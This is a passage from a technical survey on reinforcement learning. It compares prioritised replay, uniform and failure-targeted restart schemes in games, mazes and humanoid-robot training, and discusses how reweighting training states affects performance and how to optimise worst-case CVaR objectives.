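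Reducing the noise in the priorities did not generally make prioritised replay better than uniform replay, so Panahi and colleagues doubt that noise explains the result. Noise can still do a lot of harm when rare outcomes are extreme. In *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026) test a choice between a safe action that always gives a reward of 2 and a risky one that gives 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, an average of only 1.

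Suppose the buffer holds 100 risky attempts, one of which earned a reward of 100 while the rest earned 0, and the network correctly predicts the average reward of 1. The prediction errors are 99 for the win and 1 for each loss. With the usual exponent of 0.6, the win makes up about 14% of the replayed risky attempts instead of 1%, which raises their average reward to about 14. The partial correction used at the start of training lowers this average to about 5, which still makes the risky action seem better than the safe one.

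In the experiment, agents trained with prioritised replay eventually learned to choose the safe action, but their average return over the whole of training was 1.59, against 1.97 with uniform replay. On a slippery grid with large penalties for falling into holes, they reached the goal 62% of the time late in training, against 86% with uniform replay. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof then used the priorities only to select a state and action, and drew uniformly from the stored outcomes of that pair. This raised the success rate to 87%, so much of the harm came from replaying unusual outcomes too often, not from giving some states more attention. Restarts avoid this distortion. Tuning the replay settings also narrowed some of the gaps.

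Larger tests suggest that the amount of replay matters. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) reports that prioritised replay performed about as well as uniform replay across 29 simulated humanoid tasks. When one agent learned 20 such tasks together, prioritised replay did modestly better but took considerably more computing time. In a small Cart Pole test, *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) reports average running times of about two minutes with prioritised replay and 20 seconds with uniform replay.

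A simple preference for recent transitions worked better. It improved learning most when the agent replayed few transitions per new step, and made little difference when the agent replayed many. Korniak and colleagues also compared three samplers whose transitions were equally recent on average but differed in variety, which they measured as entropy. The table expresses each sampler's entropy as the number of transitions that would give the same entropy if sampled uniformly. The last column gives the change in average performance over training relative to uniform replay from a buffer of one million transitions.

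| Sampler | Equivalent number of transitions | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth preference for recent transitions | 400,000 | +12.9% |
| Uniform draw from the most recent transitions | 300,000 | +4.6% |
| Strong concentration on recent transitions | 200,000 | −41.4% |

In a separate comparison, a tuned version of the concentrated method was competitive, so the size of the loss depends on the settings. These results support variety more than strict uniformity. The best sampler was about 1,000 times as likely to draw the newest transition in a full buffer as the oldest, but it could still draw any of them.

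### Extra states and accurate values

An agent can benefit from practising in states that it doesn't need for its training tasks. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with four small levels in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (*Reinforcement Learning Journal*). The agent starts each level at a different end of a cross and has to move to the centre. Each level has its own background colour, so along the best routes the colour perfectly predicts the right move. An agent trained with PPO solved all four levels but failed when the background was white. Practising from every end of the cross in every colour breaks the link between colour and action.

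Their main experiments use Four Rooms, a grid where the agent must pass through doorways to reach a goal. They trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on 200 others, whose combinations of doorways and goal did not appear in training. They ran each method 20 times for 8 million steps per run. When they added a small number of random transitions to the replay buffer of a deep Q-learning agent, its performance on the training levels hardly changed and its test performance rose slightly. But its value estimates became less accurate on average across all the states of the training levels.

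The loss of accuracy comes from deep Q-learning's training targets, which include the network's estimate of the best action's value in the next state. A random move may lead to a state where the agent has never tried that action, so the estimate there is little more than a guess. Extra transitions of this kind add coverage but also train the network on wrong values.

Weltevrede and colleagues' method, Explore-Go, instead provides coverage by varying the states from which training starts. At the beginning of each training episode, the agent explores for a random number of steps. It then treats the state it has reached as a new start and trains only on what happens afterwards. Because it follows its ordinary learning policy from there, it learns what its own choices lead to. Explore-Go doesn't require a simulator that can restore saved states.

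Explore-Go improved test performance with both deep Q-learning and PPO, although the PPO agent did worse on the training levels. All methods had the same total number of environment steps, and Explore-Go's exploratory steps counted toward that total, so it trained on less data than the others. A method that kept exploring throughout training tried more of the possible states and actions, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse on the test levels. Making the deep Q-learning agent explore more also gave worse test results than Explore-Go.

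The pattern suggests that agents benefit most from extra states when they also learn accurate values there. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully isolated this effect, since their methods differ in other ways. Most of their tasks involve reaching a particular place or position. The results favour starting episodes from a broad range of states over adding random transitions to the buffer, but the experiments don't include a method that starts more episodes in low-performance states.

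### Temporary access to every stage

Training may need a broad range of starting states only for a limited period. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that avoid a good option because they haven't learned to carry it out well. A small network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which does little harm if the overlapping features rarely occur together. But if they do occur together in an option the agent seldom chooses, the agent performs that option badly, earns little from it and keeps avoiding it.

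One experiment uses a four-stage task. At each stage, the agent can leave with an immediate reward or try to advance towards a larger final one. If it handles the attempt badly, it has to repeat the stage, which uses up some of its limited time. An agent that is poor at advancing therefore gets little practice in the later stages.

Shi and colleagues made two copies of each partly trained agent and gave both the same amount of further training. One copy always started at the first stage. The other started episodes at each of the four stages with equal probability for a while, then went back to starting at the first. Both copies were always tested from the first stage. In all 20 pairs of agents with a very small internal representation, the copy that had temporarily started at every stage finished with a higher return, and its advantage lasted after the ordinary starts resumed. Its average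 control error when trying to advance from the first stage was 0.219, compared with 0.610 for the other copy.

The gains also appeared in all 20 pairs when the network's observation encoder was frozen, so the agents didn't need a new representation to benefit. Agents with a much larger representation already did well and gained little.

Shi and colleagues ran a similar test in MiniGrid's DoorKey task, where the agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They mixed ordinary starts with starts after the agent had picked up the key, unlocked the door or gone through it. Success and return from the ordinary starts improved in 11 of 12 comparisons. Rebalancing replay between the phases of a task was less reliable. It raised the return in two robot tasks with one learning algorithm, but with another it lowered the return in one of those tasks from 39.9 to 28.8.

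They also prove that replay can keep the best option attractive if it gives that option enough weight. Suppose half of the training weight comes from replay and the best option needs at least 10% of the total. Replaying four options equally gives each 12.5%, which is enough, but replaying ten equally gives each only 5%. The agent might still recover with 5%, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Uniform replay is therefore most useful when there are few options.

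These experiments compare access to all stages with ordinary starts. They don't show whether the agents would have learned at least as much if the extra starts had gone only to the stage where they performed worst.

### Go-Exploit and uniform restarts in board games

Go-Exploit, described in Trudeau and Bowling's *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), applies broad restarts to AlphaZero. It stores positions from earlier games or from the program's search tree, then starts each new game from either the opening position or a uniformly chosen stored position. Despite the word "targeted" in the title, the method does not select positions based on how well the program plays from them.

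The four versions tested differed in the positions they stored and how they managed the archive. The table gives the range across the four versions, each with 30 training runs. The value error is the average squared difference between the program's predictions and the results of games that began from the opening.

| Measure | Connect Four | 9×9 Go |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against AlphaZero after 300 learning steps | 48–58% | 75–80% |
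| Win rate at the end of training | 59–64% | 64–67% |
| AlphaZero's value error | 0.196 | 0.293 |
| Go-Exploit's value error | 0.151–0.170 | 0.214–0.241 |

Go-Exploit predicted the results of games played from the opening more accurately than AlphaZero, even though AlphaZero trained only on such games. Trudeau and Bowling offer two main explanations. Go-Exploit trained on a wider variety of positions, especially late in the game. Its games were also shorter, so it completed about twice as many for the same number of training positions, and each finished game supplied a new result to learn from. The experiments don't separate the two effects, so some of the gain may come from shorter games rather than broad coverage.

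### Practice on states the agent has mastered

Uniform sampling starts many episodes in states where the agent has little left to learn. In the earlier ten-region example, 900 of the 1,000 uniform starts go to the nine strong regions and produce only about 45 failures. If the map had 100 regions and only one was weak, that region would get ten of the 1,000 starts.

Tsai and colleagues make this objection to Go-Exploit. In their experiments, Go-Exploit led AlphaZero early in training, when the program was likely to learn something from a randomly chosen position, but the lead shrank as the program improved. The average evaluation error on randomly chosen positions also fell during training, most clearly in Hex. When they continued training a strong Go program, Go-Exploit, which restarts from uniformly chosen positions, finished 45 Elo points behind AlphaZero, which doesn't use restarts, and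 87 behind Regret-Guided Search Control.

Trudeau and Bowling's results only partly fit this account. Go-Exploit's win rate against AlphaZero fell over time in Go but rose in Connect Four. Practice on mastered states can also prevent forgetting, which is why Gros and colleagues added a floor to EID. A floor or a share of uniform restarts keeps some protection against forgetting and leaves the rest of the training budget for weak states.

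## Whether targeted retraining beats uniform training at equal cost

Targeted and uniform training have both succeeded in experiments, but few experiments gave them the same resources. In those that came closest, targeted training sometimes did clearly better, mostly where the agent had to get through a few hard passages, and sometimes made no measurable difference. Most of this evidence comes from methods that record failures during ordinary training. For methods that pause training to test the agent, the published comparisons don't count the resources used for testing.

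### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison of targeted and uniform retraining gives both methods the same access to restarts. An agent with targeted restarts begins from more varied states and also begins more often from some of them, so comparing it with an agent that has no restarts can't separate the two effects. Tavakoli and colleagues added restarts from stored states to PPO, choosing the states either uniformly or by prediction error. With a simulated humanoid, both versions clearly beat plain PPO, but the uniform version did better than the prioritised one. Without the uniform version, the whole gain would have looked like a benefit of prioritising. With HalfCheetah, the prioritised version was slightly ahead. Each method had only five runs, and an informal follow-up didn't show that either version was better in general. In one environment tested in *Position*, restart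 methods also behaved much like starts drawn uniformly from all states.

The two methods should also use the same number of simulator steps, including those spent on evaluation and on returning to a restart state. Equal numbers of episodes are not enough, since an episode that ends in an early crash is much shorter than one that reaches the goal. Equal numbers of training updates are not enough either. *Stubborn* (2026), on training humanoid robots, compares runs at equal iterations and warns that this doesn't establish which method learns from fewer interactions.

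Each method needs several independent training runs, and the results should cover all of them. Gros and colleagues reported best runs in their 2023 article and left failed runs out of RARE's averages, while Eniser and colleagues had only five runs per method. More test episodes can't make up for too few training runs, because they measure one trained agent more precisely but don't show how the next agent would turn out.

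The developer should test every agent from the same states, including both ordinary starts and weak regions. Tests from ordinary starts can detect damage outside the weak regions, but on their own they can miss a successful repair if the weak region is rare. Scores from training episodes are a poor substitute because a method that starts more episodes in hard states will score lower even if its agent is equally good.

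### The price of an evaluation stage

The formula that gave 738 episodes per state comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any success rate. The table applies the formula at 95% confidence for each cell to a Racetrack map with 606 starting cells and ten evaluation stages. It then compares the total with the 110,000 training episodes that Gros and colleagues used.

| Margin of error | Episodes per cell | Episodes in ten evaluations | Ratio to training episodes |
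|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 47 | 284,820 | 2.6 |
| 0.10 | 185 | 1,121,100 | 10.2 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 4,472,280 | 40.7 |

These figures are illustrative and don't show how many episodes any experiment used, because that number depends on the rule for stopping a test. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case. Under the usual bell-curve approximation, the same precision takes about 385 episodes in a cell where the agent succeeds half the time and about 73 in one where it succeeds 95% of the time. A rule that stops as soon as the estimate is precise enough could therefore save most of the episodes on easy cells.

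Even the crudest test in the table takes more episodes than the training based on it. If the developer used all the episodes in the last row for uniform training instead, the agent could train for about 42 times as long. That might still not fix the agent's performance in a region like Racetrack's narrow alley, where the uniformly trained agent kept losing its progress. But an experiment that excludes evaluation episodes from the budget can't show whether it would.

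A good comparison would report simulator steps, network updates and computing time separately. Evaluation episodes need no network updates and can run in parallel, so they may take much less time than training episodes. A deep Q-learning agent could also learn from evaluation episodes if the developer added them to the replay buffer.

### Sending a card-game agent back to where it loses

The most informative experiment so far is in Chen and Xie's *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (November 2026). It avoids separate evaluation by counting losses during training. In Slay the Spire 2, the player builds a deck of cards while fighting through three acts, each with a boss. A winning game takes several hundred decisions. Chen and Xie trained a separate agent for each playable character.

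The most important decisions can be rare in ordinary training. In an early measurement with the character Ironclad, the third-act boss fight accounted for 7% of the agent's decisions but 59% of its losses. Because the game plays out identically given the same random seed and actions, the simulator can return to any earlier state by replaying the actions that led to it.

Chen and Xie sort restart states into twelve situations: the start of each act, and the first decision of a fight against an ordinary monster, an elite monster or a boss in each act. Every ten training updates, they count the losses in games that began from the ordinary start. A loss in a fight adds 0.65 to that fight's situation and 0.35 to the start of its act, since the player may have lost because of cards chosen earlier in the act. A loss outside a fight adds 1 to the start of the act. With these new losses written as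 D, the *failure map* L becomes

L_new = 0.5 · L_old + D.

The probability of restarting in situation s is then

p(s) = (L(s) / ΣL + 0.02) / 1.24,

where ΣL is the total over all twelve situations. The 0.02 works as a floor, and dividing by 1.24 makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the third boss causes 59% of losses, its share of the map is 0.65 × 0.59, or about 38%, and it gets about 33% of the restarts. A situation with no recorded losses still gets 1.6%. Uniform allocation would give each situation 8.3%.

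Half of all episodes are restarts. Each of the parallel simulators stores up to 16 recent states per situation and chooses only among situations for which it has a stored state. Within a situation, each stored state has the weight

w = 0.1 + 4q(1 − q), with q = (ℓ + 1) / (n + 2),

where n is the number of restarts from that state and ℓ the number that ended in a loss. This is learnability with a floor. A new state has q = 0.5 and a weight of 1.1. After eight losses in eight restarts, q is 0.9 and the weight falls to 0.46.

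The uniform control replaces p(s) with equal probabilities for the twelve situations and keeps everything else the same, including the preference for uncertain states within each situation. The comparison therefore tests only how restarts are divided among situations. It doesn't compare targeting with drawing restarts uniformly from all stored states.

The failure map counts only losses in games from the ordinary start, which avoids the build-up that can occur when it also counts failed restarts.

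### Results of the eighteen runs

Chen and Xie compared three training methods: ordinary starts only, uniform restarts and failure-driven restarts. They trained two characters, Regent and Silent, at the lowest difficulty. For each character they drew three random sets of initial network weights and trained all three methods from each set, for 18 runs in total. They fixed the design before training. Each run trained on about 50 million decisions, and each final agent played the same 1,024 new games from the ordinary start. The table gives the number of wins.

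| Character and initialisation | Ordinary starts only | Uniform restarts | Failure-driven restarts | Failure-driven minus uniform, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regent 1 | 74 | 54 | 99 | +4.39 |
| Regent 2 | 60 | 54 | 94 | +3.91 |
| Regent 3 | 80 | 106 | 131 | +2.44 |
| Silent 1 | 114 | 72 | 86 | +1.37 |
| Silent 2 | 28 | 53 | 40 | −1.27 |
| Silent 3 | 29 | 35 | 46 | +1.07 |

With Regent, failure-driven restarts had the highest win rate on all three initialisations, averaging 10.5% against 7.0% for both uniform restarts and ordinary starts. Uniform restarts and ordinary starts had the same total number of wins, 214 each, so restarts without targeting brought no average benefit.

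With Silent, the average difference was only 0.4 points, and it changed sign on the second initialisation. In the same row, failure-driven restarts led to 12 more wins than ordinary starts, and uniform restarts led to 25 more. Without the uniform control, the first result would have looked like a success for targeting.

Three initialisations per character is a small sample. If such differences are normally distributed, the Regent results give a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 6.1 points for the average effect. The interval for Silent is about −3.2 to 4.0 points, which is consistent with no effect or with one as large as Regent's. Silent agents trained by the same method varied widely. Among those trained only from ordinary starts, one won 114 games and another won 28.

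The methods used equal amounts of training data but different amounts of simulation. Over six runs, each method collected about 301 million decisions. To return to their restart states, the uniform runs replayed another 150 million decisions and the failure-driven runs 135 million. Failure-driven restarts beat uniform restarts with Regent while using about 3% fewer simulated decisions in total. The comparison with ordinary starts is less fair, because both restart methods simulated at least 45% more decisions.

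Chen and Xie did not test these agents starting from the twelve situations, so the results don't show in which situations the agents improved. The failure-driven method restarted more often than uniform allocation did at the starts of acts and the first two bosses, and less often in the third act's ordinary and elite fights. The third boss got 8.5% of Regent's restarts, close to its 7.2% share under uniform allocation. These agents were still weak and probably lost most games before reaching the third boss.

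A smaller pilot came closer to retraining a competent agent. It continued training a Regent agent that had won 140 of 200 test games, using each method three times for about two million decisions. The failure-driven agents beat the uniform ones by 6 and 4 points in two comparisons and lost by 3.5 in the third. The failure-driven agents won 141 games on average, barely more than the original agent. All nine runs started from the same agent, so the pilot is even weaker evidence about other agents.

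### Losses can point to the wrong stage

Even accurate loss counts can lead to practice on the wrong states. Chen and Xie illustrate this with a game in which the agent must win two stages in order. It wins the first with probability 0.6 and, if it gets there, the second with probability 0.5, so it wins the game with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

Out of 100 games, it loses 40 in the first stage. Of the 60 games that continue, it loses 30 in the second. A failure map based on these counts gives more practice to stage one. But if the same amount of practice would raise either success rate by 0.10, stage two is the better choice:

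- Improving stage one gives 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.
- Improving stage two gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

The chance of winning is p₁p₂, where p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.5 are the success rates in stages one and two. A small improvement in stage one therefore raises the chance of winning by 0.5 times its size, and one in stage two raises it by 0.6 times its size. Practicing stage one would be better only if it improved that stage's success rate more than 1.2 times as fast as practicing stage two improved its own.

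Loss counts favour early stages because every game passes through them. Giving more weight to stages with lower success rates would avoid the error here if each stage is measured alone, because stage two's rate of 0.5 is lower than stage one's 0.6. If the developer instead measures the chance of winning the whole game from the start of each stage, stage one scores 0.30 and stage two 0.50, so stage one again gets more weight.

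An agent may also lose at a later point than where it made its mistake. Chen and Xie examined 125 games that a stronger Ironclad agent had lost to the final bosses at the highest difficulty. They replayed the whole third act of each game 12 times with new decisions, and in 90 of the games no replay led to a win. For most of these losses, extra practice at the final boss would have started too late, because the agent had already built a deck that was very unlikely to win.

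Another experiment concentrated practice on the second of the two final bosses. It also added a reward for the result of each fight and repeated every practised fight four times. Regent won 102 times out of 1,024, compared with 138 after an equal number of further updates under the ordinary failure-driven method. Ironclad won 141 times, compared with 138. The experiment changed several things at once, so restart location may not explain the whole loss, but it does show that more practice at an obvious bottleneck can produce a worse agent.

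### Uniform and targeted starts in a maze with lava

Targeting had a much clearer advantage in a maze experiment from *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (Mehra, Capone and Schneider, 2025). The maze, Lava Bridge, has two large areas joined by a narrow passage between lava pits, and touching the lava ends the episode. The agent moves by choosing a force, and it gets no reward except at the goal or in the lava.

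An *auxiliary start-state distribution* is a set of start probabilities that the developer uses only in training. Mehra and colleagues took the possible starts from a few successful demonstrations, with about 150 states in the reported runs. After each episode, they updated the weight of its starting state s:

W(s) = max((H − length of episode) / H, δ).

H is the 500-step limit, and δ is a small minimum weight. An episode that ends after 50 steps gives its starting state a weight of 0.9, while one that lasts all 500 steps gives it a weight of δ. The method also adjusts the weights of similar states, so the agent doesn't have to retry every state each time its policy changes.

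Episode length is a proxy for safety that takes no extra work to measure. In this maze, a short episode usually suggests that the agent fell into the lava. The measure would work less well in a task where success also ends an episode quickly, because states beside the goal would get high weights. It would also miss an agent that wanders safely without ever reaching the goal.

The uniform control drew its starts from the same demonstration states with equal probability. Training was limited to 300,000 simulator steps, and each method had 25 training runs. Mehra and colleagues tested the agents from the ordinary starts and from a second set in other parts of the maze. The targeted agents learned a good policy within the step limit, while the uniform agents learned far more slowly and did not. The targeted agents also performed much better from the second set of starts.

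Training was even faster at first with a fixed distribution of starting states. Before training, Mehra and colleagues tried short sequences of random actions from each state, then started more episodes from the states where these sequences often ended the episode. Later in training, the agent's performance from the second set of starts fell, which they attribute to the starting-state weights no longer matching the agent's current weaknesses.

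This comparison meets most of the conditions for fairness. Both methods used the same restart states and number of training steps, and the weights came from ordinary training episodes. But it covers only one maze, which suits targeting well because the agent must cross a small, dangerous area to reach the goal. Few of the demonstration states are likely to lie in that area, so uniform starts give the agent little extra practice at crossing it.

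### Failure-weighted practice for humanoid robots

Developers of humanoid robots often train an agent to imitate recorded human movements. An episode can begin at any moment in the recording, so the targeted and uniform versions have the same restarts available. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, divide each recording into one-second bins and track the failure rate of episodes that begin in each bin. Because the mistake may come shortly before the fall, each bin also gets credit for failures in later bins:

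weight of bin s = r(s) + αr(s + 1) + α²r(s + 2) + …, up to a fixed number of bins.

Here r is the smoothed failure rate and α is a number below 1. If α is 0.8, the sum covers three bins, and only bin 10 has failures, then bins 10, 9 and 8 get 41%, 33% and 26% of the targeted starts. The final probabilities mix these weights with a uniform distribution to limit forgetting.

The ablation compares this method with and without the failure weights. The table shows how many training iterations the simulated robot needed before it could complete the whole movement.

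| Movement | Without failure weights | With failure weights |
|---|---|---|
| Footballer's goal celebration | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| One-legged balance | 2,800 | 1,800 |
| Long dance with a cartwheel | Failed after 30,000 | 8,000 |
| Long dance with jumping spins | Failed after 30,000 | 9,000 |
| Long fighting and sports sequence | Failed after 30,000 | 10,000 |

The long recordings last about three minutes, or 180 bins. If a cartwheel takes two seconds, only about one in 90 uniformly sampled starts falls within it. This may explain why the benefit was so much larger for these recordings than for the short movements. However, Liao and colleagues give just one result per movement and method, and their table compares iterations, not simulator steps.

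Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZEST*, compared versions of their training system at equal training time. They trained one agent on 15 movements for the Atlas robot and tested it with 10,000 simulated attempts per movement, each begun at the start of the recording. They removed components of the system one at a time, and performance fell when they removed failure-weighted sampling. After 10 hours the full system had the highest average success rate, but after 20 hours several of the reduced versions had narrowed the gap. The full system still did better on its weakest movements, and comparing average success alone would miss much of this benefit. Sleiman and colleagues recommend failure-weighted sampling mainly for long recordings or large collections, and for developers who need every part of every movement to work.

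The size of the gain varies widely between systems. In *Stubborn*, sampling by tracking error lowered the average joint error by only about 1%, from 120.7 to 119.4 thousandths of a radian. *EGM* (2025) used a scheme that samples broadly at first and gradually concentrates on movements with large errors. This lowered the average position error from 55.6 to 45.5 millimetres on the training movements and from 71.0 to 57.4 on movements outside the training set. Without the gradual shift, the error on the training movements was 53.0 millimetres, so most of the gain there depended on introducing the targeting gradually. In *SMASH* (2026), removing the extra practice in weak regions moderately reduced a humanoid robot's success at table tennis, mainly on balls above 1.2 metres, which were rare in the training data.

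Targeting can fail when some of the recorded poses are impossible for the robot. In *KungfuAthleteBot*, Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026) reconstructed martial-arts movements from video. A reconstructed jump may include a pose that no robot could reach, so the tracking error there stays high and error-driven sampling keeps returning to it. They instead started more episodes at moments when the recorded body is moving slowly, regardless of the agent's errors. On a backflip, this fixed distribution produced longer episodes much earlier in training than error-driven sampling.

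Lei and colleagues did not compare against uniform starts, so that result doesn't show that uniform starts would have done better. The measure may also exaggerate the difference. If each method's episodes began from its own training starts, error-driven episodes would tend to be shorter even with an equally good agent, because they began in harder poses.

Developers can limit this kind of waste. The sampling scheme in *X-WBC* (2026) reserves 10% of its probability for uniform sampling, caps the failure rate it uses at 50 times the average, and removes one-second segments on which the agent fails at least 98% of the time. The last rule is risky because the agent can fail as often on a segment it hasn't learned yet as on an impossible one. A developer who applies it too early could remove the cartwheels and spins that benefited most from targeted practice in Liao's experiments.

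## Whether improving the weakest states harms performance elsewhere

An agent that improves in its weakest states may get worse in others, for three main reasons. Reweighting the states changes the objective, so a policy that suits the new weights may not suit the old ones. Further training can overwrite what the network learned earlier. The policy may also be unable to act differently in states that require different actions. These causes need different remedies.

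### One braking level for two situations

Suppose a car should not brake on a straight but should brake fully before a bend. Its braking level x runs from 0 to 1. It scores 1 − x² on the straight and 1 − (1 − x)² before the bend. The policy has only one parameter, so x is the same in both situations. If a share w of training takes place before the bend, training maximises

(1 − w)(1 − x²) + w(1 − (1 − x)²).

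Setting the derivative to zero gives x = w. The table assumes that 20% of ordinary episodes start before the bend.

| Share of training before the bend | Braking level | Score on the straight | Score before the bend | Average over ordinary episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

Ordinary training finds the best compromise for ordinary episodes, so any other share lowers the average. At a 50% share, the weak state's score more than doubles, but the average drops by nine points. At 80%, the straight becomes the weak state.

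If the policy can set a separate braking level for each situation, the best levels are 0 and 1 whatever the weights, as long as both situations get some training, and the car scores 1 in both. The weights then affect only the speed of learning. For example, if each level starts 1 away from its best value and training follows the gradient with a step size of 0.1, the car with ordinary weights reaches a score of 0.99 after 14 updates on the straight and 57 before the bend. With equal weights, it reaches 0.99 in both after 22 updates.

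Overwriting can occur between these two extremes, when a network uses some of its parameters for both situations. Let the braking level be u on the straight and u + v before the bend. An agent that has learned only the straight has u = v = 0. If the developer then trains it only on the approach to the bend, every update raises u and v equally, and training ends with both at 0.5. The car now handles the bend perfectly, but its score on the straight has fallen from 1 to 0.75. The loss was avoidable, because training on any mixture of the two situations leads to u = 0 and v = 1, which solves both.

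Eniser and colleagues suspect this kind of forgetting in Bipedal. Such forgetting can also affect states a developer has just repaired. In image classification, *On Hard Episodes in Meta-Learning* (2021) found that models forgot hard cases more often than easy ones.

### Why weights can fade in flexible networks

Supervised learning offers some evidence about the flexible case. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each. They weighted one class's training loss up to 256 times as heavily as the other's. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had almost vanished.

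A network that classifies every training image correctly doesn't have to trade errors on cats against errors on dogs. It can lower its loss further only by becoming more confident, and the images closest to the boundary between the classes then dominate training. For simple linear models, earlier theory had shown that the boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest examples, regardless of the examples' weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later developed a formal theory of how the effect of weighting fades in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

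The effect of weighting training examples can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, the results for the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers typically stop after three or four. Penalizing large network parameters also preserved some of the example weights' influence. Removing training images of one class changed the networks' predictions, and reweighting the remaining images did not undo the change.

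Given this last result, the effect of restarts may last, because they give the agent new experience, which is more like adding examples. Prioritised replay is much like importance weighting, since it changes the emphasis on experience the agent already has. In Racetrack's narrow alley, for instance, the replay buffer lacked data that reweighting could not have supplied.

In reinforcement learning, the learning targets also change with the agent's value estimates, and even a perfect network can't predict every return because outcomes can be random. If replay overweights lucky outcomes, the value estimates stay biased however long training lasts. The supervised result therefore gives reason to doubt that every trade-off is permanent, but it doesn't show that reweighting is harmless.

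### Training directly on the worst episodes

A developer can also make CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of cases, the training objective itself. The standard method runs N episodes, finds the return q that marks the top of the worst fraction, and changes the policy in the direction

(1 / αN) · Σ (Rᵢ − q) · ∇log π(episode i), summed over episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q.

Here Rᵢ is the return of episode i, and ∇log π(episode i) is the change in the network's parameters that makes that episode's actions more likely. Because Rᵢ − q is never positive, training makes the actions from bad episodes less likely, with the strongest effect for the worst episodes.

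*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) identifies two problems with this method. First, it wastes most of its data. With α at 1%, each update uses only four of 400 episodes. Second, the agent can't learn from good episodes because they are left out of the calculation, a problem the paper calls "blindness to success".

The Guarded Maze shows how improving the worst returns can lower the average. The agent gets 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path passes a guard post. A guard is there in 20% of episodes and takes 32 points on average, so the expected loss is 6.4 points. The agent would lose more than that to the extra steps on the long path, so the short path has a better average return, but the long path has a better worst-5% return.

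Under standard CVaR training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was ever among the worst 5%. After about ten updates, the worst episodes in most batches all had the same return of −32, because the agent had wandered around without reaching either the guard or the goal. Rᵢ − q was then zero for all of them, and learning stalled. If a share b of episodes has this same lowest return, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

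n · exp(−2N(b − α)²).

With b at 25%, α at 5% and 400 episodes per batch, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million.

CeSoR separates bad conditions from bad actions. Its sampler identifies the conditions behind roughly the worst 20% of episodes in each batch, such as a costly guard, and makes them more common in later batches. CeSoR gives oversampled episodes a smaller weight in the update, so the objective remains the CVaR under ordinary conditions. Training also begins with all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst fraction α over the first 80% of the run. In the maze, the agent learned the long path only with both the sampler and the gradual narrowing. Without the narrowing, updates still ignored successful episodes, and without the sampler, the agent preferred the short path.

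In a driving task, CeSoR's worst-1% cost was 28% lower than with either standard method. In the third task, the agent rents servers to handle user requests, which surge about once every 72 episodes. CeSoR's worst-1% cost was 44% lower than that of an agent trained for the average, but its average cost was 7% higher. Compared with standard CVaR training, CeSoR lowered the worst-1% cost by 17% and the average cost by 33%.

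In the server task, the agent trained for average performance normally kept four servers running and CeSoR's agent kept five, and both added more during surges. The standard CVaR agent kept eight running at all times. Much of the apparent loss in performance from training for robustness therefore came from a poor training method.

*Return Capping* (2025) avoids the waste differently. It keeps every episode but replaces any return above a cap C with C. Suppose C is exactly the return at the top of the best policy's worst fraction α. That policy's capped average is then

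α · CVaR + (1 − α) · C,

and no policy with a lower CVaR can match it. Maximising the capped average therefore also maximises CVaR, and the agent can still learn that a success is better than a failure. The difficulty is that the right cap depends on a policy the developer has not found yet.

### Oversampling hard tasks

CVaR over tasks is easier to optimise than CVaR over episodes. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, an agent has to adapt to a new task from a little experience, such as running with an unknown body mass. Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues (2023) prove in *Train Hard, Fight Easy* that the gradient of CVaR over tasks is the ordinary policy gradient, averaged over the worst tasks. This holds because the agent's policy can't change how often each task comes up. The average includes all episodes from those tasks, even the successful ones.

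The same argument applies to start regions. Training for the worst-10% CVaR over Racetrack's cells would mean starting every episode in the tenth of the map where the agent currently performs worst. EID, which gives low-scoring regions more starts, is a milder version of this.

Greenberg and colleagues first tried running ordinary tasks and training the agent only on those where it did worst. The agent failed to learn in every HalfCheetah environment. When the robot's mass varied, its average return was 113, compared with 1,558 for the same learning algorithm without this filtering. Their main method, RoML, uses a sampler like CeSoR's to select hard tasks before running them, and trains on all the tasks it runs.

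RoML was added to two standard meta-learning algorithms, VariBAD and PEARL, for 18 comparisons with simulated robots. Each comparison used 30 training runs and 1,000 test tasks. The return on the worst 5% of tasks rose in all 18, though in one case by a single point. The average return rose in five and fell in 13. The table shows three contrasting results.

| Robot and what varies | Learning algorithm | Worst-5% return, without and with RoML | Average return, without and with RoML |
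|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mass | VariBAD | 1,072 → 1,259 | 1,558 → 1,581 |
| Humanoid, mass | VariBAD | 1,283 → 1,378 | 1,645 → 1,580 |
| HalfCheetah, mass, head size and damping | PEARL | 800 → 808 | 1,655 → 1,437 |

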